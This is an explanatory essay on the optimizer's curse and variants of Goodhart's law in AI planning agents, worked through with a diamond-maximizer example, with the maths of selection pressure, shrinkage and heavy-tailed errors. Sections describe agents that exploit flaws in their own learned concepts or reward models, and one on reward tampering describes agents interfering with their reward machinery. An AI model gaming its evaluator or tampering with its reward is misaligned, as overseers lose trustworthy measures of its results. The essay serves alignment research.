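# Do optimising agents exploit their own learned concepts? The optimizer's curse and the evidence

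## What does it mean for an agent to exploit its own concepts?

An agent that plans imagines several courses of action, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one whose predicted result it rates highest. If the agent is or contains a trained neural network, it rates those results with concepts it learned in training, and learned concepts contain errors. AI safety researchers have long asked whether a planner that searches hard enough will settle on plans that its concepts overrate. Part of the worry is statistical, since the option that looks best out of many tends to turn out worse than it looked. This is called the optimizer's curse. The rest of the worry is about how learned systems make decisions, which researchers disagree about.

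The usual example is an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer*, the alignment theorist Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying such an agent, and chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond in a place as the number of carbon atoms there that are covalently bonded to four others.

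A trained agent recognises diamonds using a learned concept rather than by counting bonds. A learned concept is an internal pattern that responds to a kind of thing and that the agent's decisions can use. The concept's activation is how strongly it responds to a given input, such as an image, a text or an imagined plan. Suppose the agent judges each plan by how strongly the imagined outcome activates its diamond concept. A world model predicts what a sequence of actions would bring about, and an evaluator, here the diamond concept, scores the prediction. A planner proposes sequences of actions and compares their scores. In the simplest design, it takes the argmax, the highest-scoring option it considered.

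The score is a proxy (U) for the true value (V), the diamond that the plan would really deliver. The difference between them is the error, X = U − V. With invented numbers, and with activation rescaled to kilograms so that the subtraction makes sense, the agent might face this choice:

| Imagined plan | Score (U) | Diamond delivered (V) | Error (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow diamonds in a reactor at its normal setting | 90 | 88 | 2 |
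| Fill a hall with cut glass under bright lamps | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Run the reactor at ten times its rated pressure | 160 | 5 | 155 |

An argmax planner picks the overpressured reactor because its world model fails to predict that the reactor will burst. Its diamond concept correctly recognises the imagined outcome as a heap of diamonds. With a corrected world model, the planner picks the cut glass instead. This time the prediction is accurate but the concept is wrong, because it responds to sparkle and facets as well as to diamond. Both plans are adversarial inputs because they score highly through an error in the machinery that evaluates them. The term doesn't imply that there is an adversary. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a process that only keeps high-scoring outputs can concentrate on an evaluator's mistakes without representing those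 mistakes anywhere.

Real networks contain concepts that steer their choices. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels, out of 128 at one layer, whose activations track where the cheese is. When they replaced those activations with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's most probable move at a fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting a single activation by hand was often enough to send the network to a spot with no cheese.

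Language models do something closer to rating an option by how strongly it activates a concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. The more strongly an activity activated the model's concept of "blissful", the more the model tended to prefer it (correlation 0.71). Artificially adding that concept's activation pattern while the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players from head-to-head results.

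Training can also introduce errors into an internal evaluator. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction inside Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach to a task is going well. They then trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and activation along this direction rose when the copies used the word. When asked to put the word into variable names, these copies wrote code with fewer comments, much as the original model did when the researchers raised the activation directly. Using the word in a variable name has no bearing on whether the code works. However, none of these experiments had the model search for options that raise the activation, so they show an error in the evaluator but not a model exploiting that error.

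### Who does the searching

Published evidence on adversarial inputs comes from three situations, and the differences between them matter more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

Sometimes an outsider optimises inputs against a network. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. The classifier played no part in choosing the mosaic. An outsider can also attack a planning system this way. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) considers an attacker who makes small changes to the images that a world model receives, so that its predictions mislead the planner. The planner then optimises the wrong objective, but it was the attacker who found the error.

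In another case, optimisation shapes a trained system, and a separate grader supplies the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised the outputs of language models against a reward model, a network trained on judgements of which of two answers is better. The errors are in the reward model, and the search happens in training the language model or in selecting among its answers. Whether a finished agent would itself adopt a high grade as its main aim, which the literature calls grader-optimisation, is a separate and disputed question.

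The diamond agent belongs to neither group, because its own search exploits its own concept. Tian and colleagues study a real system that partly resembles it. Their planners search for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image, and the researchers call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts success but the plan fails when carried out. On some tasks, a longer search replaced a plan that worked with one that failed, even as the predicted outcome kept improving. The resemblance to the diamond agent is only partial because engineers wrote the search procedure and fixed the measure of distance to the goal.

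A network can also learn to plan without a built-in planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent has no explicit world model, yet it represents for each square of the board whether and in which direction it will push a box, and it revises these representations before it moves. Bush and colleagues count this as planning because the agent forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. The diamond example concerns this kind of agent, but the experiments did not test whether the agent's planning exploits its concepts.

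Outside attacks such as the tabby-cat mosaic prove that a classifier has errors and that somebody with full control of the pixels can find them, but not that an agent would find similar errors in itself or prefer plans that exploit them. The diamond agent can present its concept only with outcomes that its world model predicts from some sequence of actions, and perhaps no plan that it can think of leads to an outcome that the concept misjudges. Even if such a plan exists, the agent's search has to find it. Wahi makes the same distinction between the behaviours that a method could in principle produce and those that a given optimiser discovers. The outside attacker also wants the high score for its own sake, while an agent might stop at the first plan that seems good, or decide in some way that does not push activation upwards at all.

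### Measuring how hard a search selects

Comparing such cases requires a measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly options are selected for a high score. The simplest measure is the number of options. In best-of-n, a system generates n options independently and keeps the one with the highest score. A diamond agent that picks the highest-scoring of ten plans applies less pressure than one that picks from a thousand.

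Counting does not work for methods such as training, which do not draw options and discard some of them. For these methods, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution of choices q has moved from a reference distribution p. It is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over options y drawn from q. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

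For best-of-n the two measures are linked by a simple bound:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, we label each option with its percentile u in the reference distribution, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, and assume no ties. A single random draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times that of a single draw. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, log n + (n − 1)·log u, over the best of n draws. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

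For n = 10, the formula gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. A hundred times as many plans adds only about 4.5 nats. Gao and colleagues' largest run, with n = 60,000, reached about 10 nats.

Much of the literature treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output nearly every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n draws. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language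 Models*, gave a second proof and the conditions for exact equality, chiefly that scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. The bound is still in common use. For example, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses it to put different reward models under the same optimisation pressure at a given n.

Neither KL nor the number of candidates works as a scale for comparing all methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher reward, reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and they advise against comparing methods by KL. A model's KL can grow large through changes unrelated to the score. The number of candidates is also misleading when a search uses earlier results to choose later candidates. The standard planner in the study by Tian and colleagues samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds,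 9,000 in all, but it draws each new batch from near the previous winners, so the search is not equivalent to best-of-9,000.

Pressure also does harm only when errors can change which option the agent picks. In Wahi's example, a proxy overstates every option by the same constant, so it still ranks them perfectly and no amount of selection makes the choice worse. By contrast, suppose a diamond agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of generating the cut-glass plan on each attempt. The plan has about a 1% chance of appearing in ten draws and about a 63% chance in a thousand. If it outscores every plan for getting real diamonds, the agent picks it whenever it appears.

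### Tampering and wrong goals

Two other failures are easily confused with this one. The first is reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds and receives, at each step, the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent tampers if it interferes with the program that computes this number, with the feedback that trains the program, or with the information that reaches it. The paper does not count gaming a flawed reward function as tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) classes adversarial inputs to a reward model as gaming, and notes that a better reward model would in principle cure gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or alters the reward model itself.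 The agent that fills a hall with glass has altered nothing in its own machinery, and its error occurred while it was imagining outcomes, before it acted.

The maze network studied by Mini and colleagues is an example of an agent that learned the wrong goal. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes ignores the cheese and navigates competently to that corner. A diamond agent might likewise have learned to collect whatever comes in velvet boxes. Such an agent would fail even on the first plan it thought of, whereas an agent that exploits its concept does well on ordinary plans and badly on the highest-scoring ones. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since one could redescribe any flawed concept of diamond as a flawless concept of something else, such as "diamond or well-lit glass". In practice, one can tell the two apart by checking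 whether the failure grows with n.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Problems with proxies are generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people rely on it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that had been grouped under this name, and each has a counterpart in the diamond agent.

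Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. The agent's estimates of how much diamond each plan yields are randomly a little too high or too low, and the top-ranked plan is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It isn't necessarily ruinous, because the chosen plan may still be the best available even if it yields less than estimated.

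Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favours cases so extreme that the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Among the stones in the agent's training, those that sparkled more were more likely to be diamonds. But only lamps and mirrors sparkle more than any real gem, so the plans with the most extreme activations are the ones that produce lamps and mirrors. Gao and colleagues suspect this variant is the main reason the true score in their experiments eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising.

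Causal Goodhart occurs when an agent acts on something that correlates with its goal but doesn't cause it. For example, an agent seeking diamonds may learn that diamonds and armed guards occur together, so its concept of diamonds also responds to guards. If the agent then hires guards, it breaks the correlation and gets no diamonds.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, a dealer who works out what activates the agent's diamond concept can cut cheap stones to match and sell them to the agent as diamonds. When the agent is only searching through its own plans, there is no such party, so any failure must come from the other three mechanisms, even if the winning plan is an adversarial input in the technical sense.

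## Why is the best-looking option usually worse than it looks?

Suppose a diamond agent's concept overrates plans no more than it underrates them. The plans the agent carries out will still tend to deliver less diamond than their scores indicate, because the agent only carries out the highest-scoring plans, and a plan is more likely to score highest if the concept overrates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that selection produces it even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler were writing for decision analysts, whose clients commission estimates of several investments and choose the one with the highest estimate.

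The best-known related effect is the winner's curse in auctions. If an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids an estimate that is randomly too high or too low, the winner probably guessed too high. Smith and Winkler cite earlier work, including a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, and a 1984 article by Harrison and March on "postdecision surprise", the gap between an outcome and its estimate. Van Hasselt notes in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) that researchers have rediscovered the bias several times.

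The proof takes two inequalities. Let option i have true value Vᵢ and score Uᵢ, and let the scores be unbiased, so that Uᵢ averages Vᵢ over the possible errors. Call the option with the highest score k and the option with the highest true value m. Then

Uₖ − Vₖ ≥ Uₘ − Vₖ ≥ Uₘ − Vₘ

The left-hand inequality holds because no option scores higher than k, and the right-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than m. The errors don't affect which option is m, since that depends only on the true values, so Uₘ − Vₘ averages zero. The expected disappointment, the average of Uₖ − Vₖ, is therefore at least zero. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, it is zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option.

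The argument doesn't require normal distributions, independent errors or equal amounts of noise. The average is over many decisions, or over the many slightly different concepts that training might have produced. It isn't over repeated scorings of one plan, because a trained concept normally gives the same plan the same score, with the same error, each time. If the concept also overrates plans in general, that bias adds to the overestimate.

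### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since every option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so if that were 20 kilograms of diamond, the expected disappointment would be 17 kilograms.

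With n equal options, the expected disappointment is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general integral, which for the maximum reduces to

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. For the maximum to be x, one of the n draws must land at x and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The integral has no general closed form, and Gwern, who compares several approximations, recommends computing it numerically. It comes to about 1.54 for ten options, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Going from ten options to a thousand therefore roughly doubles the disappointment. The growth is slow because normal errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare.

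Equal options are the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. To study cases where one option really is better, Smith and Winkler gave the three options true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and kept the noise at one. An error in their simulation made the disappointment figures they printed for this case wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) still reproduces the old figures.

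| Separation (Δ) | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The corrected figures fall much more slowly than the original ones. At a separation of one, the disappointment is still more than half the standard deviation of the noise, whereas the original paper reported less than a quarter. It becomes negligible only when the gaps between options are about three times the typical error. A planner that generates many small variations on a good plan will rarely have gaps that large among its leading candidates.

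However, variations on one plan probably share many of their errors, and shared errors reduce the curse. Ben-Haim reprints an example from the original paper in which two options are equally good and each estimate is either high or low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option is overrated 75% of the time, because at least one estimate is high that often. If the errors always agree, both estimates are high half the time and low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. Negatively correlated errors make the disappointment worse. But an error that all reactor plans share can still mislead the diamond agent when it compares a reactor with a mine.

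### Does it matter if the choice is still the best one?

An agent could be wrong about how much diamond its plan will yield and still have picked the best plan. An agent that could only say which of two plans is better might make exactly the same choices, but it would have no estimate for the result to fall short of. On this view, the curse is a problem only for predicting the yield, and people who want diamonds should care only about which plan the agent chooses.

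In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman similarly writes that a naive estimate of the value of the optimizer's decisions is too optimistic, but that the decisions themselves aren't bad. The corrected table supports this. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. Even if every mistake landed on the worst option, its choices would be worth 0.46 on average, compared with zero for picking at random. The option with the highest estimate is always the best bet if the estimates are equally noisy, their errors are normal, and the agent has no other reason to favour one option.

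Overestimates do cause bad choices when the agent uses them for a further decision. Gelman's example is a decision tree, in which someone must value a situation before knowing which options it will offer. If they average the highest estimates from each later choice, they will overvalue the tree. The simplest case is deciding whether to act at all. Suppose carrying out any of the three worthless options means giving up 0.5 units of value. The highest estimate exceeds 0.5 about two times in three, and each time the agent gives up 0.5 for nothing. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms have a similar problem, because they base each value estimate on the highest estimate for the next step.

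The objection also fails when some estimates are noisier than others. Turner (2022), writing as TurnTrout, illustrates this with a raffle whose winner may choose any one prize. One prize is a book with a true value of 10, and the winner's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 1. The other n prizes are widgets with a true value of 1, but the winner's estimates of these have a standard deviation of 4. Every estimate is unbiased. If the winner takes the prize with the highest estimate, the results are as follows:

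| Number of widgets | Average estimate of the best-looking widget | Chance of taking a widget | Average true value of the prize taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 14.0 | 99.6% | 1.04 |

The second column is 1 plus four times the expected maximum of n standard normals. It passes the book's average estimate of 10 somewhere between ten and a hundred widgets, and beyond that point the winner usually chooses a widget. The book is available in every row, yet a winner who considered only ten widgets would do far better than one who considered a thousand. This is a loss in true value, so it would matter even to someone who didn't care about disappointment.

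In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky gives a harsher example with only ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that trusts its estimates will pick a losing action about 90% of the time and lose about $17 on average, although half of the actions would have earned $10.

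*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* shows a similar pattern in a simulated search over a landscape where some regions are noisier than others. Drawing more samples eventually lowered the average true value of the chosen point, until the search did worse than picking at random. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that the top-scoring option can be predictably the wrong one if the assessments vary enough in reliability.

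A diamond agent's errors would probably be larger for some plans than for others. It has learned its concept of diamond from many ordinary stones and perhaps a few reactors, so its errors on plans involving those should be small. It has seen few halls of cut glass, so its errors there could be large in either direction. The more plans it imagines, the more likely it is to choose an unfamiliar one whose value it overestimates. This can happen even if it doesn't list the plans one by one. As Yudkowsky notes, a search that climbs step by step towards higher scores is also choosing among many possibilities, and it follows any upward error along its path.

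### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy is to treat a score as evidence about the true value and combine it with the agent's earlier beliefs. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the true values of its options. It also needs to know how noisy its scores are. It uses these to calculate each option's posterior mean, the average true value given the scores, and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean.

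For normal distributions the correction is simple. Suppose that true values have mean zero and variance var(V), and that errors are independent of them, with mean zero and variance var(X). Given a score u, a true value of v implies an error of u − v. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given u is proportional to the density of v times the density of that error. The logarithm of this product is, apart from a constant,

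−v² / (2 var(V)) − (u − v)² / (2 var(X))

Because this is quadratic in v, the true value given the score is again normally distributed, and its mean lies at the peak of the quadratic. Setting the derivative to zero gives v/var(V) = (u − v)/var(X), and solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

The agent thus multiplies each score by a fraction between zero and one, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. If the mean of the true values isn't zero, the agent applies the same fraction to the distance between the score and that mean.

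*How much do you believe your results* (Neyman, 2023) works through the example of an official who runs trials of two thousand health interventions, whose true quality has a standard deviation of one. If the noise in a trial also has a standard deviation of one, the official should believe half of the result, so a measured benefit of 4 suggests a real benefit of 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of three, the official should believe only 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, of the result. Suppose half of the trials are of each kind. If the official ranks the interventions by their raw results, those from the noisy trials will fill the top ten. If the official first shrinks each result to the fraction worth believing, the top ten will almost certainly all come from the precise trials.

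Shrinkage also solves the raffle winner's problem. Suppose the winner's prior is that prizes have a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The fraction is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for the book and 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36 for a widget. An estimate of 10 for the book shrinks to 9.1. To match that, a widget would need an estimate of 23.5, which is more than five standard deviations above its true value. Even with a thousand widgets, the winner would choose a widget in fewer than one raffle in a thousand.

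If the prior and the noise model are correct, an agent that chooses the option with the highest posterior mean will not be disappointed on average. The scores determine which option k the agent chooses, and given those scores, the expected true value of k is its posterior mean by definition. This holds for every set of scores, so it holds on average over all of them. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses the same reasoning to show that these choices are on average at least as good as those based on raw scores. The option with the highest raw score has a posterior mean no higher than that of k, so its expected true value is no higher either.

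Even unbiased scores need correcting, because "unbiased" only means that plans with the same true value have scores that average to that value. Among all plans that would deliver 10 kilograms of diamond, for example, the scores average 10. But the agent knows a plan's score and wants to know its true value. If most plans deliver much less than 10 kilograms, many of the plans that score 10 are worse plans whose errors raised their scores. Neyman points out that this is true of any single result, even if nobody selected it for being the highest.

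A better estimator can't remove the need for a prior. Van Hasselt notes that no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased for every possible set of true values. The Bayesian correction doesn't contradict this, because its errors cancel only on average over the prior.

An agent can avoid disappointment without a prior by making two independent estimates of each option. It chooses using one set of estimates and takes its forecast for the chosen option from the other. The errors in the second set did not affect the choice, so they still average zero. Machine-learning researchers do this when they select a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. But the method corrects only the forecast, not the choice. The agent in the raffle would learn that its widget is worth about 1 only after choosing it. If it used that information to choose again, the second set of estimates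 would no longer be independent of the choice. The diamond agent would also need a second concept whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

### Errors in the correction itself

The proof that shrinkage works assumes that the agent's prior matches the actual distribution of true values. An agent whose prior is too broad doesn't shrink its scores enough. For example, suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of one, and the agent chooses the best-scoring of a thousand plans. The winning plan's score averages 4.6, but its true value averages 2.3. If the agent believes that true values have a standard deviation of three, it multiplies the score by 0.9 and expects 4.1. It then overestimates the plan by 1.8, only a little less than the 2.3 it would with no correction. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that wrong priors are usually too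 broad, because people express ignorance by making their priors broad.

That agent still chooses the right plan, since it shrinks every score by the same fraction. Errors about the noise are more dangerous because they can change the ranking. Yudkowsky objects to the Bayesian remedy on these grounds. He argues that if the prior or the variance estimates have large flaws anywhere, a search over a very wide space of plans will select for those flaws, just as it selects for flaws in the original scores.

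For example, suppose again that true values have a standard deviation of 1, and that the agent assumes the noise in every score does too. This is correct for 990 of its 1,000 plans, but the noise in the other ten has a standard deviation of 10. The best score averages about 4.6 among the ordinary plans and about 15.5 among the misjudged ten, so one of those ten wins about 98% of the time. The agent halves the winning score, as Bayes' rule requires given its beliefs, and expects the plan to be worth about 7.7. It should have divided the score by 101 and expected about 0.15. If the agent had considered only ten plans from the same mixture, there would usually have been no misjudged plans among them, and the plan it chose would have had a true value of about 1.

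Yudkowsky lists several conditions under which an agent could still search a large space safely. The agent might have a good prior and know how noisy its estimates are, or its estimates might be very precise. Most of the noise might affect all plans alike. Or the best plans might be better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates, as in the bottom row of the corrected table. A wide search is dangerous when none of these conditions holds, and we cannot assume that any of them holds for a learned concept.

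A reliable prior would have to specify how common excellent plans are, since that determines whether a very high score is more likely to come from an excellent plan or a large error. It would also need the right amount of noise for every kind of plan the search can reach, including kinds absent from training. Finally, it would have to describe which errors occur together and how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

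Demski had written that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional Goodhart (selection for noise), but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He considers realizability, the requirement that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true, which is weaker than requiring a fully correct prior. He thinks even this is unrealistic for an agent in the real world, because the agent is a small part of that world and cannot hold a complete description of it. If no hypothesis is true, the agent can keep collecting evidence and still be systematically wrong.

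However, an agent that repeatedly finds that plans scoring 100 deliver 80 can lower its expectations until no predictable gap remains, a property called calibration. Demski thinks calibration deals with selection for noise better than Bayesian updating alone. People who run many experiments do something similar when they estimate their priors from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) also gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, drawn from a common distribution, so that an unusual experiment can be adjusted differently from the rest.

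An agent's experience helps least with the options that differ most from those it has tried. An agent that has carried out a hundred ordinary plans knows a lot about its errors on ordinary plans, but Demski accepts that scores more extreme than any it has met remain a concern. *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, makes the same point about a system's designers. The actions that look best are usually unlike those whose true value the designers have data on, so the agent has to rely on its prior belief about how far to trust their scores.

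Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions in the Bayesian method are supposed to come from, and proposes a rule that doesn't require a full distribution: set a minimum acceptable value, then choose the option that can withstand the largest error before it falls below that minimum. An option's robustness is its estimate minus the minimum, divided by the typical size of its error. If the raffle winner requires a value of at least 5, a book estimated at 10 has a robustness of (10 − 5)/1 = 5, and a widget estimated at 14 has a robustness of (14 − 5)/4 = 2.25, so the winner takes the book. The rule doesn't need a prior over values, but it does need the typical size of each option's error. In the example with ten misjudged plans, it would fail in the same way as the Bayesian correction.

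Even a perfect correction protects the agent only against errors relative to what it treats as the truth. Yudkowsky distinguishes between the agent's current estimate, the formal target it is estimating, and what its designers wanted. Suppose the diamond agent treats its concept as an estimate of how human labellers would classify a photograph. As it learns more about labellers, its concept may come to match their judgements. But if labellers would mistake well-lit glass for diamond, the agent can predict their answers perfectly and still fill the hall with glass. It then selects options that the labellers misjudge, and it has no reason to correct their mistakes.

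Goodhart's curse is Yudkowsky's name for the claim that optimising a proxy finds the places where the proxy exceeds the true value. He concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this happens, and he gives a counterexample. If the proxy and the true value are positively correlated and jointly normal, the true value of the highest-scoring option will be less extreme than its score but probably still very high, and choosing that option is the best strategy available.

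## When does selecting harder stop producing more of what was wanted?

Yudkowsky expects Goodhart's curse to get worse as an agent becomes more capable, because a wider search finds smaller flaws in the same concept. In his jointly normal counterexample, however, a wider search keeps increasing the amount of diamond the agent can expect. If the error in that example is independent of the true value, the expected amount is a fixed fraction of the score, so doubling the winning score doubles it.

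Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal case to errors that depend on the true value. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance, with all means at zero. If the agent only accepts plans that score above a high threshold m, then

E[V | U > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Under joint normality, the expected true value changes linearly with the score, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the score. Harder selection therefore keeps helping as long as the score and the true value are positively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, as selection gets harder, this correlation shrinks towards zero within the selected group even while the true value keeps rising. A weak correlation among an agent's highest-scoring plans is therefore not in itself a sign of harm.

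Later work has identified some of the conditions for the curse that Yudkowsky left open, mostly about how often very large errors occur and which plans have them.

### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X and, for its clearest results, assumes that V and X are independent. In its model, the agent picks a random plan from those that score at least a threshold t. Selecting harder means raising t, and keeping the top 1% of plans is roughly like taking the best of a hundred.

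If the error in a plan's estimated value is independent of its true value, the plans whose estimates pass a threshold t are at least as good on average as the plans the agent started with. A plan of true value v passes if its error is at least t − v, and the chance of that never falls as v rises. At worst, selection does not improve the average, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

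Whether this happens depends on the tails of the error and of V. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected V grows without limit as t rises if V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, as it does for normal errors. They also prove that expected V returns to its starting level if the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger condition) and the tail of V is lighter by more than a factor of t. This happens, for example, when V is normally distributed and the error follows a power law.

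A high score can come from high real value, large error, or some of each. Suppose the value V and the error X are independent standard normal variables, and the agent demands a total of 10. The probability density of a pair (v, x) is proportional to exp(−(v² + x²)/2). An even split of 5 and 5 gives an exponent of −25, while a value of 0 and an error of 10 gives −50, so the even split is e²⁵ times as likely. Because extremes are so rare, a high score is most likely to come from value and error together.

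Now suppose value and error both have densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed. For a score of 10, an even split between them gives an exponent of −4.47, and putting everything into one gives −3.16. It is now more likely that one variable is extreme than that both are moderate, so a very high score is nearly all value or nearly all error. If error has the heavier tail, the score is nearly always mostly error.

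A smaller example shows the ways expected yield can change as the score rises. Suppose each plan delivers either one kilogram of diamond or none, with equal probability, and the error in its score has density p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a plan with score s delivers the kilogram are p(s − 1) to p(s), because a plan that delivers it needs one unit less error to reach that score. The table gives the expected yield for three kinds of error.

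| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With normal errors, an error one unit smaller is much more likely far out in the tail, so a plan with an extreme score almost certainly produces the diamond. Laplace errors have exponential tails, where an error one unit smaller is always e times as likely, so higher scores stop being more informative. Student's t errors have power-law tails, and far enough out, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely. An extreme score then gives almost no information about whether the plan produces the diamond, and the yield returns to 0.5, the same as for an unselected plan.

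*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that these three outcomes hold generally when the true value is bounded and the error is independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already tied the strength of Goodhart's law to the tail of the error's distribution. For bounded values and power-law errors, it suggests as a rough limit that the fraction of options kept should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the value's. If a proxy's correlation with the true value is 0.99, the smallest fraction this limit allows is the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

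These results describe limits that a real search may never approach. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the true value of the best-of-n choice began to fall before n reached 512 when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at 512, although by the same theorem it must eventually fall back. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which value and error both follow power laws and the decline begins only when the agent keeps about one option in four million. An agent that has only ever benefited from searching harder may not have searched hard enough to reach the decline.

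### Why a KL penalty does not contain heavy tails

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually know that the reward model has errors. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise average U − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope that a model with a low KL divergence will keep producing texts that the reward model judges accurately. In this case the grader is separate from the trained system, but the mathematics also shows what KL fails to measure about any kind of selection.

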